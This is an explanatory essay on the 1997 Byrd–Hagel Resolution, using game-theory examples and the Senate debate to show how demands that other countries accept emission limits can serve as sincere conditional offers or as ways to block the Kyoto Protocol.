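# The Byrd–Hagel Resolution and Reciprocity Demands as a Way to Avoid Commitment

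## Why countries make their own limits conditional on others

The Byrd–Hagel Resolution is a statement of opinion that the United States Senate adopted by 95 votes to 0 on July 25, 1997, while governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. According to Ackerman's summary for Congress, *Global Climate Change* (2001), the Senate's view was that the United States should not sign any agreement at Kyoto that committed developed nations but not developing ones to limit greenhouse gas emissions by a certain date, or any that would do "serious harm" to the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway, in November 1998, but no president sent it to the Senate for approval, and the United States never became a party.

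A reciprocity condition is a statement that one party will accept a limit only if named others accept one too. Senators heard similar demands over treaties on chemical weapons and refrigerant gases, and in 2025 and 2026 AI companies and governments said they would slow the development of AI if their rivals did. Some of these statements are conditional offers, meaning that the party would act if the others did. A blocking condition prevents commitment, either because nobody can meet it or because the party that set it would not act even if somebody did.

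A country that burns less coal bears the cost itself, but every country benefits from a more stable climate, including those that cut nothing. Benefiting from others' cuts without sharing the cost is called free riding. A government that expects other countries to free ride may agree to limit its own emissions only if they limit theirs, even if it wants a more stable climate.

Limits in one country can also push the restricted activity into other countries, an effect known as leakage. Byrd described it when he introduced the resolution on June 12, 1997, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997). He argued that if only the industrialized countries had binding limits, American companies would find it cheaper to move their factories to countries without them, and the jobs would follow. He did not want developing countries "harboring industrial fugitives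 from the developed world's mandatory emissions controls." On this account, the country with the limit loses industry, and much of the same gas is still emitted elsewhere.

One reason to set a reciprocity condition is to protect against free riding and leakage. Another is to gain bargaining leverage by holding back something a government would be willing to do, in the hope that others will accept limits of their own in return. According to Ackerman, the United States tried this with the Kyoto Protocol when it at first delayed signing to encourage developing states to take a fuller part in reducing emissions. Finally, a government that does not want a limit can ask for something it does not expect to get, then cite the refusal as its reason for not committing.

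### The same words from two countries

An example with invented numbers shows how these motives differ. If either of two countries restrains its emissions, it produces a benefit worth 3 to itself and 3 to the other, and bears the cost alone. If neither acts, both get 0. The table shows one country's net result for three possible costs.

| Cost of its restraint | It acts alone | Both act | Only the other acts |
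|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +4 | +3 |
| 4 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| 7 | −4 | −1 | +3 |

Suppose each country's restraint benefits both countries by 3. A country whose restraint costs 4 loses 1 by acting alone (3 − 4) but gains 2 if both act (3 + 3 − 4). Its government is sincere when it says "we will if you will," because the country does better with joint restraint than with joint inaction. A country whose restraint costs 7 loses 1 even when both act (3 + 3 − 7), so it would prefer the agreement to fail. Its government can still announce the same condition, and has some reason to, since it would be blamed for a flat refusal. Listeners therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether a government wants the agreement to succeed.

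The same arithmetic applies to any number of countries, *n*. Let *b* be the benefit that each restrained country gives to every country, and *c* the cost of restraint. Compared with a world where nobody acts, a country gains from acting alone if *c* is less than *b*, and from universal restraint if *c* is less than *nb*. Sincere protective conditions come from the countries in between, where *b* < *c* < *nb*. With two countries and a benefit of 3, that means a cost between 3 and 6. Adding countries widens this range, so a limit that isn't worthwhile for two countries may be worthwhile for a hundred, provided that most of them join.

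A country can be sincere in this sense and still have a motive to cheat. The country with a cost of 4 prefers a deal to no deal, but the last column shows that it would do better still if only the other country acted, getting 3 rather than 2. Conditional offers therefore usually come with a demand for verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping to a limit.

The top row shows how conditions can give a country leverage. A country with a cost of 2 gains 1 by acting alone, so it needs no protection. But suppose its neighbor has a cost of 4. If the first country acts unconditionally, the neighbor does nothing and gains 3. If the first country makes its restraint conditional, and the neighbor believes it, the neighbor must choose between joint restraint, worth 2, and nothing. It joins, and the first country gains 4 instead of 1. However, the tactic relies on a bluff. If the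 neighbor refuses and the first country carries out its threat to do nothing, it loses the 1 it would have gained by acting alone, and an emissions cut that would have happened anyway does not.

Leakage can turn that bluff into a real need. Suppose a third of the restricted activity moves to the neighbor whenever one country acts alone, which reduces the benefit from 3 to 2 and costs the country a further 1 in lost business. The country with a cost of 2 now loses 1 by going first (2 − 2 − 1). If both countries have limits, the activity has nowhere to go, and the country still gains 4. An honest condition therefore depends partly on how much industry would really move. In his speech, Byrd predicted that industry would move but did not estimate how much.

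Real governments cannot estimate their own payoffs from limiting emissions with much confidence. Two letters in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), the committee's report on the resolution, cite very different estimates for the United States. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, cited a forecast that returning American emissions to 1990 levels by 2010 would cut national output by more than 4 percent a year. The Association of American Railroads cited the Stanford economist Alan Manne, who found losses of 1.0 to 2.5 percent for a stricter target, 20 percent below 1990 levels by the same year. Both associations supported the resolution and had little reason to seek low estimates, yet the stricter target had the smaller estimated loss.

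The railroads also show how people with different costs can support the same condition. Byrd said that the economic sacrifice "may not be onerous if all nations will pull together," which is what a sincere party in the middle row would say. The railroads' association estimated that emission limits would reduce coal traffic and the revenue from it by 25 to 54 percent, and it held that the science did not justify the measures under discussion. A Chinese limit would not have restored the lost coal traffic, so the demand that developing countries join was welcome to the railroads whether or not anyone met it.

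### How a treaty comes to bind the United States

The Senate could make this demand because of its role in American treaty-making. The president's officials negotiate a treaty and sign it. Signing settles the text and, as Ackerman explains, is a public declaration that the government intends to join. It also obliges the country under international law not to defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until the government makes clear that it will not join. Signing does not oblige the country to carry out the treaty.

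For a treaty to bind the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements on Climate Change* (2010), the president must submit it to the Senate, the Senate must give its advice and consent, and the president must then ratify it. The Senate's consent permits the president to ratify, although people often say that the Senate itself ratifies treaties. The treaty must also have entered into force internationally, which usually requires a set number of other countries to ratify it.

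A treaty can stop at any of these points. Nothing in this procedure requires a president to submit a signed treaty. If the president submits it, the Senate refers it to its Committee on Foreign Relations, which may report it favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation, or take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not die when a Congress ends, so it can wait in committee for decades. If it reaches the floor, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification," which needs two-thirds of those present and voting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). When all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat it. Only a simple majority is needed to attach reservations or other statements affecting how the treaty applies. A senator with doubts can therefore oppose a treaty or support it with conditions.

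Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, an international commitment that does not go to the Senate as a treaty. Senators had tried to prevent this in advance on climate. When the Senate approved the 1992 climate convention, the Foreign Relations Committee stated on the record that any later decision to adopt emission targets and timetables would need the Senate's advice and consent. The George H. W. Bush administration had told the committee that it expected to submit a protocol containing them to the Senate. Ackerman notes that these assurances may lack the legal force of a formal condition, but doubts that any administration could ignore them.

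The Byrd–Hagel Resolution was a sense-of-the-Senate resolution, which is a formal statement of the chamber's opinion and not a stage of this procedure. Such a resolution never goes to the president for signature and has no legal force. It could not stop the administration from negotiating or signing, and it did not commit any senator to a later vote. It could still inform the president and foreign governments of the Senate's views. Foreign governments watch these statements closely for shifts in American foreign policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Sense of” Resolutions and Provisions* (2016). Hagel argued on constitutional grounds in June 1997 that if senators waited until the negotiations were over, it would be too late to give the president their advice, and they could only grant or withhold consent.

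However, the vote revealed more about which treaties the Senate would reject than about which it would approve. Ninety-five senators opposed a certain kind of treaty, nearly three times the number needed to defeat one, so the warning was credible. But a treaty that met the condition would still have needed 67 votes in a full Senate, and the resolution didn't show how many senators would have voted for it. Unlike the imaginary country, a legislature does not have a single cost of restraint. Its members may agree on the condition but disagree about what they would do if other countries accepted it.

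### The 1992 convention and the Berlin Mandate

The treaty under negotiation in 1997 was an addition to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which opened for signature in 1992. A framework convention sets out aims and general duties and leaves the detail to later agreements, often called protocols. This one aimed to stabilize greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. The Senate consented to it on October 7, 1992, and it entered into force on March 21, 1994.

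The 1992 UN climate convention divided countries into two groups. The industrialized countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and most of Europe, are listed in Annex I and called Annex I Parties. All others are non-Annex I parties. The Byrd–Hagel Resolution called this second group "Developing Country Parties" and counted 129 of them, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. All parties took on general duties, but only the Annex I Parties accepted a specific, nonbinding aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. By Byrd's account in June 1997, the United States and the vast majority of developed nations had not achieved it, and countries such as Russia had done so only because their economies had collapsed.

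The division rests on a principle that the parties called "common but differentiated responsibilities." All countries share the duty to protect the climate, but they do not owe the same effort. In the preamble (United Nations, 1992), the parties noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low, and that the developing countries' share would grow as they met their social and development needs. Under Article 3.1, developed countries therefore "should take the lead." This wording suggests that others will follow at some point, but the article does not give a date, and much of the later dispute was about timing. A government could fully accept the principle and still disagree with others about whether developing countries should start five or fifty years later.

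When the Senate passed its resolution, the convention already contained a reciprocity condition that ran the other way. Under Article 4.7, the extent to which developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries deliver the money and technology they have promised.

The Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body, held its first session in Berlin in March and April 1995. In a decision known as the Berlin Mandate, the delegates found the existing commitments of the Annex I Parties "not adequate" for the years after 2000 and opened negotiations on a new legal instrument. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000) reproduces the mandate's main terms. The negotiators were to set numerical objectives for limiting and reducing the emissions of Annex I Parties. They were to "not introduce any new commitments" for all other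 parties, but would reaffirm the general duties of 1992 and continue to advance them.

The Mandate exempted developing countries for only one round of talks, so a government that believed in taking turns could read it as the industrialized countries' turn to act. The 1992 aim had not been legally binding, so the stakes rose in 1996 when the American government began to call for targets that would be.

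The Senate's demand for new developing-country commitments in the same period conflicted with the Mandate. To meet it at Kyoto in December 1997, the parties would have had to undo a decision they had made two years earlier with the American delegation's agreement. They had the power to do this, and some American transport unions wanted the administration to ask for it, but under the rules of the talks the demand was close to impossible to meet in the 1997 treaty. The resolution also covered agreements after Kyoto, which the Mandate did not restrict, so other governments could have chosen to meet the demand in a later treaty.

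## The Byrd–Hagel Resolution: text, debate and vote

The final text, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), has eleven "whereas" clauses, followed by only two numbered paragraphs stating the Senate's opinion. Most of the clauses give background, including the Berlin Mandate's exemption for developing countries and a change in American policy in July 1996, when Under Secretary of State Timothy Wirth first called for legally binding targets for industrialized countries. In the others, the Senate judged the exemption "environmentally flawed," expected developing countries' emissions to pass those of the United States and other industrialized countries as early as 2015, and believed that the proposals under negotiation "could result in serious harm" to the American economy.

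The first numbered paragraph describes two kinds of agreement that the United States should not sign, at Kyoto or later. Part (A) rules out an agreement that would "mandate new commitments" on emissions for the Annex I Parties, unless Developing Country Parties must also accept "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" their own emissions "within the same compliance period." Part (B) rules out an agreement that "would result in serious harm to the economy of the United States." Hagel described the parts as two tests, and because the word "or" joins them, failing either one was enough for refusal.

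Part (A) applies only to compulsory commitments, because it uses the word "mandate." Another voluntary agreement like that of 1992 could have left developing countries out entirely and still met this test. The word "new" means that those countries could not only reaffirm their general duties of 1992, which was all the Berlin Mandate required of them. "Specific scheduled" excludes promises without content or dates. However, "limit or reduce" allows emissions to rise. Suppose a country emits 100 million tons a year and expects to emit 200 million by 2010. A binding ceiling of 160 million tons for that year would limit its emissions without reducing them below the current level.

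Under the second numbered paragraph, the president should send the Senate, with any agreement that needs its consent, a detailed explanation of the laws or regulations needed to carry it out and an analysis of its financial costs and other effects on the economy. The sequence is a little odd because under part (B) the president has to judge the economic harm before signing, but senators asked to see the analysis only when the treaty reached them.

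Byrd introduced the resolution on June 12 with 45 cosponsors. He said that he and Hagel would consider changes to the wording, but both numbered paragraphs stayed the same until the vote on July 25. Byrd made the only substantive change on June 18, when he added a final "whereas" clause stating that it was "desirable" for the Senate's majority and minority leaders to appoint a bipartisan group of senators to monitor the negotiations and report back.

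Part of the reason for this addition was clerical. Fourteen more senators wanted to be cosponsors, and Byrd wanted the resolution reprinted with their names, but he explained in the Congressional Record (1997) that he could get a reprint only if the text also changed in substance. He also had a use for the group, which he imagined "leaning over the shoulders of the administration" during the talks. The Senate's leaders set it up, and by Byrd's account in the Congressional Record of January 1998, senators and staff from the group joined the American delegation at Kyoto.

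### Equal cuts or some scheduled limit

Senators who voted for part (A) disagreed about what it required of developing countries. In the floor debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), they interpreted it in ways that would have led to very different treaties.

Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, interpreted the resolution most strictly, saying that developing nations would have to comply with "the same regulations at the same time in the same treaty." Mitch McConnell of Kentucky similarly argued that unless every nation agreed to the same emission levels and timetables, those with an advantage would have no reason to negotiate later. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* also described the resolution as a call for all countries to meet "scheduled reductions,"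 which omits the option of a limit that still allows emissions to grow.

Byrd rejected the strict reading several times. In June he told the Foreign Relations Committee that every country's contribution should be "unique and binding" and should suit its level of industrialization, and he read the sentence twice for emphasis. On July 25 he said the Senate was "certainly not" insisting on identical levels of emissions. He did not want to choke off the development of Mexico or China. A country's first steps could be relatively modest and become more demanding, provided they led to a specific goal within a fixed period, perhaps five, seven or ten years.

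He then confirmed this in two colloquies, exchanges that senators put on the record to establish what a text means. Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat who had declined to cosponsor the resolution, asked whether it required identical commitments. Byrd said that this "would not be a correct interpretation." John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, asked whether developing countries would have to accept the same commitments whatever their incomes and emissions, and Byrd again said no. Bingaman said he could support the resolution with this clarification, and he wanted the administration to treat Byrd's explanation as the authoritative one.

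Byrd's last speech before the vote suggests that slower growth in developing countries' emissions would have been enough to satisfy the resolution. He objected to "unchecked emissions growth" from new but inefficient plants, and said that American negotiators must bring back commitments that China and other large emitters would "grow in a smart way." But he had also said that morning that developing countries must commit themselves to reductions, starting immediately. The resolution's phrase "limit or reduce" is a better guide than his speeches, and it allows for a scheduled ceiling above current emissions. The resolution did not require equal cuts, and on its plain wording it did not require developing countries to make any cuts.

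Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, saw this as a defect. He observed that some people had read the clause as a demand for identical emission levels and others as a demand only for matching timetables. Under the second reading, he warned, industrialized countries could end up with stringent and perhaps unattainable levels while developing countries took on lax, easily reached ones. The objection is serious because a ceiling above what a country would have emitted anyway does nothing for the climate or for that country's competitors. Byrd wanted commitments to be "serious" and the schedule to be "as aggressive and effective" as possible, but no senator said how low a ceiling would have to be.

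The timing was also unclear. Byrd told Bingaman that developing countries' commitments should begin "at the same time" as developed countries' commitments. A few minutes later he told Chafee that they should begin "during the same compliance period," which could mean several years later if the period was long. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat who had worried that this phrase would kill the treaty, took the looser view. He said that the United States wanted other countries to start reducing while it was reducing, but that a country without the money or technology might need two, three, five or more extra years to reach a goal. Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, thought that industrialized countries could start first, as long as the others committed themselves to making measured reductions before the period ended. In expecting reductions, he went further than the text.

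Finally, senators had not settled how many countries had to accept limits. The clause applied to all 129 Developing Country Parties. Byrd concentrated on large and fast-growing emitters such as China, India, Mexico, Indonesia and Brazil, but he also said that "all nations" must take steps when the treaty was signed. Bingaman pointed out that the list included both South Korea and Gambia. He said the world should expect much more from South Korea, but he wanted some minimum even from Gambia. If negotiators had won binding limits from only the ten largest developing economies, they could not have been sure that they had met the condition.

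These differences would have mattered in a vote on a treaty. Byrd's explanation of what he meant did not bind Lott or McConnell. If 34 senators held to the strict reading, a treaty that satisfied Byrd would still fail. The Senate's advice to the president was therefore less definite than the 95 votes for it made it seem.

### The conflict with the Berlin Mandate

Even the mildest reading conflicted with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd called its exemption for developing countries a "fundamental blunder." In June he had complained that the industrialized countries "gave away the store" and got nothing in return.

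Some supporters of a treaty tried to reconcile the two documents. Lieberman said that governments could carry out the Mandate in a way consistent with the resolution, since both allowed for different responsibilities. Near the end of the debate, Kerry said that he saw nothing in the resolution inconsistent with the Mandate. Byrd used his remaining time to correct him, saying that the text was inconsistent with it, "and I intended to say that." Kerry then took back part of his remark, explaining that he had meant the possible approaches to timetables and compliance. Byrd was right. Developing countries might have been able to start later than others, but a promise in the Kyoto treaty to do so would still have been a new commitment.

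On June 19, Wirth told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations how the administration planned to bring developing countries in gradually. All developing countries would report their emissions every year and take measures that were also worthwhile for other reasons. Newly industrialized ones, such as Mexico and South Korea, would accept binding obligations at Kyoto, though perhaps with different targets from the American one. A later agreement would set binding obligations for every country, including China and India.

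Wirth considered this close to what the Senate wanted. Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, said Wirth had told another committee that Byrd's resolution was "largely on the button." Wirth and Byrd both wanted developing countries to accept binding limits, but Wirth was willing to sign a treaty first and negotiate most of those limits afterward. Byrd would not accept a promise "to only negotiate at a later date." He feared that once China had built inefficient power stations and factories, it would be reluctant to pay for refitting them, and that industries leaving the United States would give it another reason to refuse limits.

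Byrd did suggest one way around the deadline. If developing countries could not agree to limits in December, he asked in June, "why not in January?" Frank Murkowski, an Alaska Republican and a cosponsor, was more flexible. He wanted negotiators to try for commitments from all countries, but said that if they ran out of time, Kyoto could perhaps produce a "roadmap" toward them. That sounds much like the third step of Wirth's plan, which Byrd had rejected. These remarks suggest that some sponsors were thinking about how other governments could meet the condition. They also show that the sponsors had not agreed on how much delay they would accept.

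### Serious harm to the economy

A treaty with commitments from all countries, including every limit Byrd wanted for China, would still have failed part (B) if it seriously harmed the American economy. Senators did not define serious harm or set a threshold for lost output or jobs. They also did not say who would make the judgment or mention the damage from climate change that a treaty might prevent.

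The senators had no agreed estimate of the economic cost of limiting emissions. Hagel cited a forecast by the consulting firm Charles River Associates that keeping emissions at their 1990 level would slow economic growth by 1 percent a year at first and by 3 percent later. In an article that Hagel placed in the record, the former congressman Jack Kemp used the same firm's work to predict the loss of 250,000 jobs. The AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, expected losses of 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs, and Wendell Ford of Kentucky spoke of 600,000 a year. On the other side, Representative Wayne Gilchrest of Maryland cited a 1991 National Academy of Sciences study in the committee's hearings. The study found that the United States could cut or offset its emissions by 10 to 40 percent at low cost or at a saving.

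The administration had promised its own economic model for more than a year. According to Hagel, Janet Yellen, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told a House committee shortly before the vote that the effort had failed and that trying to assess the effects would be futile. Byrd concluded that without an official assessment it was "impossible to make specific judgments" about particular industries, while Hagel concluded that the treaty had "no hope" of passing the second test.

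The two tests overlapped, because some of the predicted harm came from leakage. Murkowski cited a study by Argonne National Laboratory, a government research center, on the effects of a treaty without meaningful commitments for developing countries. It projected that 20 to 30 percent of the energy-intensive basic chemical industry could move to those countries over 15 to 30 years, that American steel production could fall by 30 percent, and that every primary aluminum plant in the country could close by 2010. Byrd was more cautious, describing the laboratory's preliminary results as worrying in the worst case. Real limits on developing countries would have given fewer plants a reason to move, so a treaty that passed part (A) would have had a better chance of passing part (B). But the United States would still have faced the cost of using less coal and oil.

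One way to reduce that cost was emissions trading, in which a company or country that finds cuts expensive pays another to make them instead. Wirth told the committee that, according to some studies, trading could lower the cost of a treaty by up to half. Baucus pointed to the American market in sulfur dioxide permits, which had cut that pollutant at less than a tenth of the cost industry had predicted. Kerry, Chafee and Lieberman wanted trading in the treaty, and Kerry and Lieberman complained that the resolution did not mention it. Byrd thought negotiators might explore it, for example by letting Americans buy credits from Russia. Hagel replied to Kerry that he opposed "any sort or form of emissions trading." Byrd and Hagel therefore disagreed about one of the main ways to make a treaty affordable. A cheaper treaty based on trading might have satisfied Byrd on part (B) while giving Hagel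 a new reason to vote against it.

### The interests behind the condition

Several of the sponsors came from coal states. Byrd represented West Virginia, Ford and McConnell represented Kentucky, and Michael Enzi of Wyoming described his state as the nation's largest coal producer. McConnell said that 25,000 jobs in Kentucky depended directly on the coal industry, and that energy taxes hit coal harder than any other energy source. Mining companies and the railroads that hauled coal would have lost business under an American emissions limit regardless of what China did.

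Manufacturers and their workers had more to gain from the condition itself. Limits on foreign competitors would have removed part of the threat to steel and aluminum workers' jobs. Jerry Jasinowski, president of the National Association of Manufacturers, testified that new restrictions would push American investment into developing countries with little or no benefit to the environment. According to Kemp's article, the AFL-CIO's executive council held that an agreement could not work unless it bound developing nations to the same commitments as the United States. That condition was much harder to meet than Byrd's. Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland Democrat, gave jobs as her only reason for supporting the resolution.

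Farm groups had made their demands before the resolution existed. In November 1996, 18 agricultural organizations wrote to President Clinton about possible limits on diesel fuel, fertilizer and livestock. They complained that binding controls would apply only to developed countries and would put American farmers at a disadvantage. But they asked him to withdraw his support for legally binding caps until scientists agreed more strongly that the caps were justified, and to delay the agreement beyond December 1997. New commitments from China or Brazil would have met neither request. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican who put the letter in the record, was also worried about energy taxes. He cited a university study which found that a tax proposed in 1993 would have cost Kansas farmers between $1,311 and $4,531, depending on where in the state they farmed.

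Industry also took the argument to the public. The Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads* preserves material from a campaign that ran newspaper and television advertisements against the treaty that year. By contemporary accounts, the campaign cost millions of dollars. Its television slogan was "It's not global and it won't work." In one commercial, a hand cut up a map of the world until the United States seemed to be the only country left with responsibility. The advertisements also raised fears of gasoline at $1.79 a gallon and higher food prices. Even if developing countries had joined the treaty, which would have made the slogan unusable, the campaign could still have warned about gasoline prices.

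This advertising does not explain the vote. Sixty senators had signed on to the resolution by June 18, within a week of its introduction, so advertisements from the second half of the year could not have recruited them. Any that ran after the July 25 vote could have affected only the argument over the treaty itself. The earlier pressure came from the farm groups' letter, the June hearings and the interests of the senators' own states.

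Opponents of the resolution also applied pressure. The committee's hearing record includes a notice from the environmental group Greenpeace about a protest in which it dumped coal and oil barrels on the Capitol steps. Greenpeace called the resolution a "Byrd-Brained" attempt to derail the treaty. House members introduced a rival resolution on June 25. According to ProPublica's *H.CON.RES.106*, it urged the United States to lead in negotiating legally binding targets that would begin in 2005 and bring emissions substantially below 1990 levels. Most of its 54 cosponsors were Democrats, and it saw no major action after July 16.

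### Why treaty supporters voted yes

By the morning of the vote, the resolution was certain to pass. Byrd had 64 cosponsors, and ProPublica's *S.RES.98* lists the 65 sponsors, including him, as 45 Republicans and 20 Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records that the resolution needed only a simple majority. Crow (1997) wrote in the *Oil & Gas Journal* column *Watching Government* that passage "isn't much in question." Treaty supporters therefore had to decide whether to oppose the resolution publicly or try to influence how people understood it.

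Most of those who spoke also agreed with the resolution's central claim. Baucus said industrialized countries produced about 60 percent of greenhouse gas emissions and developing countries the rest, and that nobody could solve the problem by addressing only 60 percent of it. Bob Kerrey, the Nebraska Democrat, warned that increases in one country would soon cancel out cuts in another. Neither man wanted identical targets, but both could vote for the resolution because they believed its wording allowed different ones, as Byrd had said on the record.

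Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, said that she supported a global warming treaty and that rich countries had emitted more per person and could better afford the costs. She also said that the resolution would strengthen the American bargaining position. However, using the resolution as leverage required senators to hide that they might accept less, so a sincere supporter of a treaty and a determined opponent would cast the same vote.

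Senators who opposed any climate treaty also voted for the resolution. Kerry said during the debate that some cosponsors did not want any treaty, did not accept the science, or hoped that nothing would happen. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican and cosponsor, confirmed that he was one of them. He supported the resolution but said he would oppose ratification "regardless of what happens," because he did not believe the science and did not trust the administration's figures. He would therefore have voted against a treaty even if developing countries had met the resolution's condition.

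Byrd and Hagel could support the same resolution without agreeing on whether they wanted a treaty. Byrd said that he was "not out to kill the treaty," and that he believed human activity was probably warming the earth and there was reason to act now. But he said that if the treaty exempted developing countries, he would publicly join in its "assassination." Hagel said at the start of the debate that the need for a treaty was "questionable" and its harm certain. Byrd told the Senate that their views came together in the operative text.

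The debate format did little to bring out such differences. Hagel had announced two hours of debate, with two amendments in order (Congressional Record, 1997). Roberts, who had two minutes to speak, complained that his colleagues wanted to catch their planes at noon. Kerry had an amendment but chose not to offer it after his exchange with Byrd. A separate vote on emissions trading or on identical targets might have divided the 95 senators and shown what they wanted.

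### Two imaginary Senates

An example with invented numbers shows how little a unanimous vote can reveal. Two imaginary Senates each have 95 members present. Some members would approve a climate treaty even without limits for developing countries, others would approve it only with such limits, and the rest would never approve it.

| | First Senate | Second Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Would approve the treaty anyway | 30 | 30 |
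| Would approve only if the condition is met | 40 | 20 |
| Would never approve | 25 | 45 |
| Votes for a resolution stating the condition | 95 | 95 |
| Votes for the treaty, condition not met | 30 | 30 |
| Votes for the treaty, condition met | 70 | 50 |

Both Senates can pass the resolution 95–0. The members in the middle row agree with the resolution's conditions. Those who would never approve a treaty can vote for it because it makes a treaty harder to conclude. Those who would approve a treaty even if the demand isn't met can vote for it, as Murray did, because they hope the demand will help to get a better one.

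Two-thirds of 95 is 63⅓, so a treaty needs 64 votes. If developing countries refuse limits, it gets 30 votes in either Senate and fails, so the resolution is an accurate warning in both cases. If they accept limits, the treaty passes in the first Senate with 6 votes to spare, but in the second it falls 14 votes short. For foreign governments, the first Senate's resolution is therefore a conditional offer, while the second's is a blocking condition, even though 50 of the second Senate's 95 members would have voted for the treaty once the condition was met.

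The two cases differ in how many senators would never approve the treaty. With 95 senators voting, 32 are enough to defeat it. If that many would vote no regardless, other countries can't win approval by meeting the condition, even if the remaining 63 sincerely hold it. A second condition makes the votes even harder to get, because some senators in the middle group might be satisfied with China's limits but still vote no over the cost to the economy.

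The debate of July 25 does not show how large this group was in the real Senate. Inhofe was the only senator who said he would oppose the treaty whatever happened. Kyl presumed that many supporters of the resolution agreed with him that the United States should "under no circumstances" accept legally binding limits. If they did, the group could have numbered close to 32 or more. About two dozen senators spoke or submitted statements, and some of them, such as Kerry and Lieberman, clearly wanted a treaty. Around 70 others voted yes without explaining in that debate what they would do if developing countries agreed.

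## From the vote to the American rejection of Kyoto, 1997–2001

President Clinton announced his terms for a climate treaty on October 22, 1997, about three months after the Senate's vote and six weeks before the Kyoto conference opened. The United States would propose a binding target of returning emissions to 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, followed by cuts below that level over the next five years. But it would not "assume binding obligations unless key developing nations meaningfully participate" (White House, *Remarks by the President on Global Climate Change*, 1997).

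Clinton's demand was also a reciprocity condition, but an easier one to meet than the Senate's. He asked for meaningful participation only from "key" developing countries, rather than all 129 Developing Country Parties, and did not say which countries were key, what counted as meaningful participation, or when it had to begin. This vagueness gave his negotiators room to compromise, but foreign governments could not tell what to offer. The position did not satisfy the resolution's supporters either, and the next day one senator complained that it fell "woefully short" of the resolution, according to the Congressional Record.

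Clinton also promised some measures regardless of what other countries did, while leaving further steps conditional. The unconditional measures included up to $5 billion in tax cuts and research spending over five years, and 20,000 solar energy systems on federal buildings by 2010. They were modest and consisted mostly of incentives. Clinton put off a national emissions trading program for about a decade, at which point it would help the country meet its binding targets. Without a treaty there would be no such targets, so in effect the strongest domestic measure also depended on other countries.

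### The agreement at Kyoto

The delegates at Kyoto decided by consensus, so a determined group of countries could keep a provision out of the text. Developing countries refused to accept targets, and the protocol contained none for them.

The American target also changed, becoming stricter when most senators wanted it weaker. *Why the United States did not become a party* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang 2010) describes how the American delegation bargained hard for the 1990 level until Vice President Al Gore arrived and instructed it "to show more flexibility." The delegation then agreed to cut emissions to 7 percent below 1990 levels in the period 2008–2012. The Europeans had wanted a 15 percent cut.

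The administration argued that the real cut was only about 3 percent. Three of the treaty's six gases had a later baseline, 1995, and countries could count more of the carbon dioxide that forests and other "sinks" absorb. Byrd told the Senate in January 1998 that he had seen no numbers to support this calculation.

Both percentages understate the task, because American emissions were growing. According to Byrd's speech in the Congressional Record (1998), the country would have to cut its emissions to more than 30 percent below their expected level in 2008–2012. If emissions in 1990 were 100, the target was 93, which is 30 percent below an expected level of about 133. Most of the effort would therefore go into avoiding growth that had not yet happened.

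The delegation did better on the cost of compliance. It won a five-year compliance period that started later than the Europeans wanted, and international emissions trading, including the right to buy allowances from Russia, whose economic collapse had left it with a surplus. At the Pentagon's insistence, it also secured exemptions for fuel used in international transport and in multilateral military operations under the United Nations. A *Washington Post* article that Byrd placed in the record suggested that the administration wanted to deny Republican critics an argument about national security. The negotiators did address the Senate's concerns on points that other governments were willing to concede.

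The Senate's main demand was participation by developing countries, and Stuart Eizenstat, who led the American team, called the failure to secure it "perhaps the single disappointment," according to The Planning Report (1997). Clinton wished the agreement were "a little stronger" on this point but still thought it very good, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997). The State Department's *The Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change* (1998) described the protocol as a "down payment" on meaningful participation.

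Clinton argued that joint projects had opened the way for developing countries to participate. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, an industrialized country could pay for cleaner plants in a developing country and earn credits toward its own target. This could reduce emissions cheaply, but the host country did not accept a limit, and the investor could use the credits to emit more at home. The projects did not meet the Senate's condition, even under Byrd's mild interpretation.

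### Signature without submission

On January 29, 1998, Byrd said that the protocol met neither of the resolution's standards and had "virtually no chance" of two-thirds approval. He was plainly right that it failed the standard on developing countries. His claim about economic harm went further than his evidence, since he also said that nobody clearly understood the treaty's effects yet and that the Senate would have to withhold judgment on the target.

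He did not consider the treaty dead. In a letter to Clinton in December, he had called it a "worthwhile work in progress" and said he looked forward to commitments from nations such as China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea and Argentina. This list was much closer to Clinton's "key developing nations" than to the resolution's full list. He still accepted gradual limits, but said in his speech that they had to fall within the same 2008–2012 period. He thought it would be easy to tell whether a country was making its best effort, because "we will know it when we see it."

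Byrd urged Clinton not to sign yet. He feared that developing countries would conclude that the president had "talked tough" but was signing anyway, and would hold out longer. At a Senate hearing in February, Hagel similarly told Eizenstat that signing a flawed treaty meant "giving away our leverage." Crow (1998), in *Warming issues*, reported that the administration had again pledged not to sign until it could persuade developing nations to reduce their emissions. However, as Crow relayed the testimony, Eizenstat said only that the administration had not decided when to endorse the treaty. He planned to have the Group of Eight and similar bodies lobby developing countries, and to ask the World Bank not to finance energy projects that contributed to global warming.

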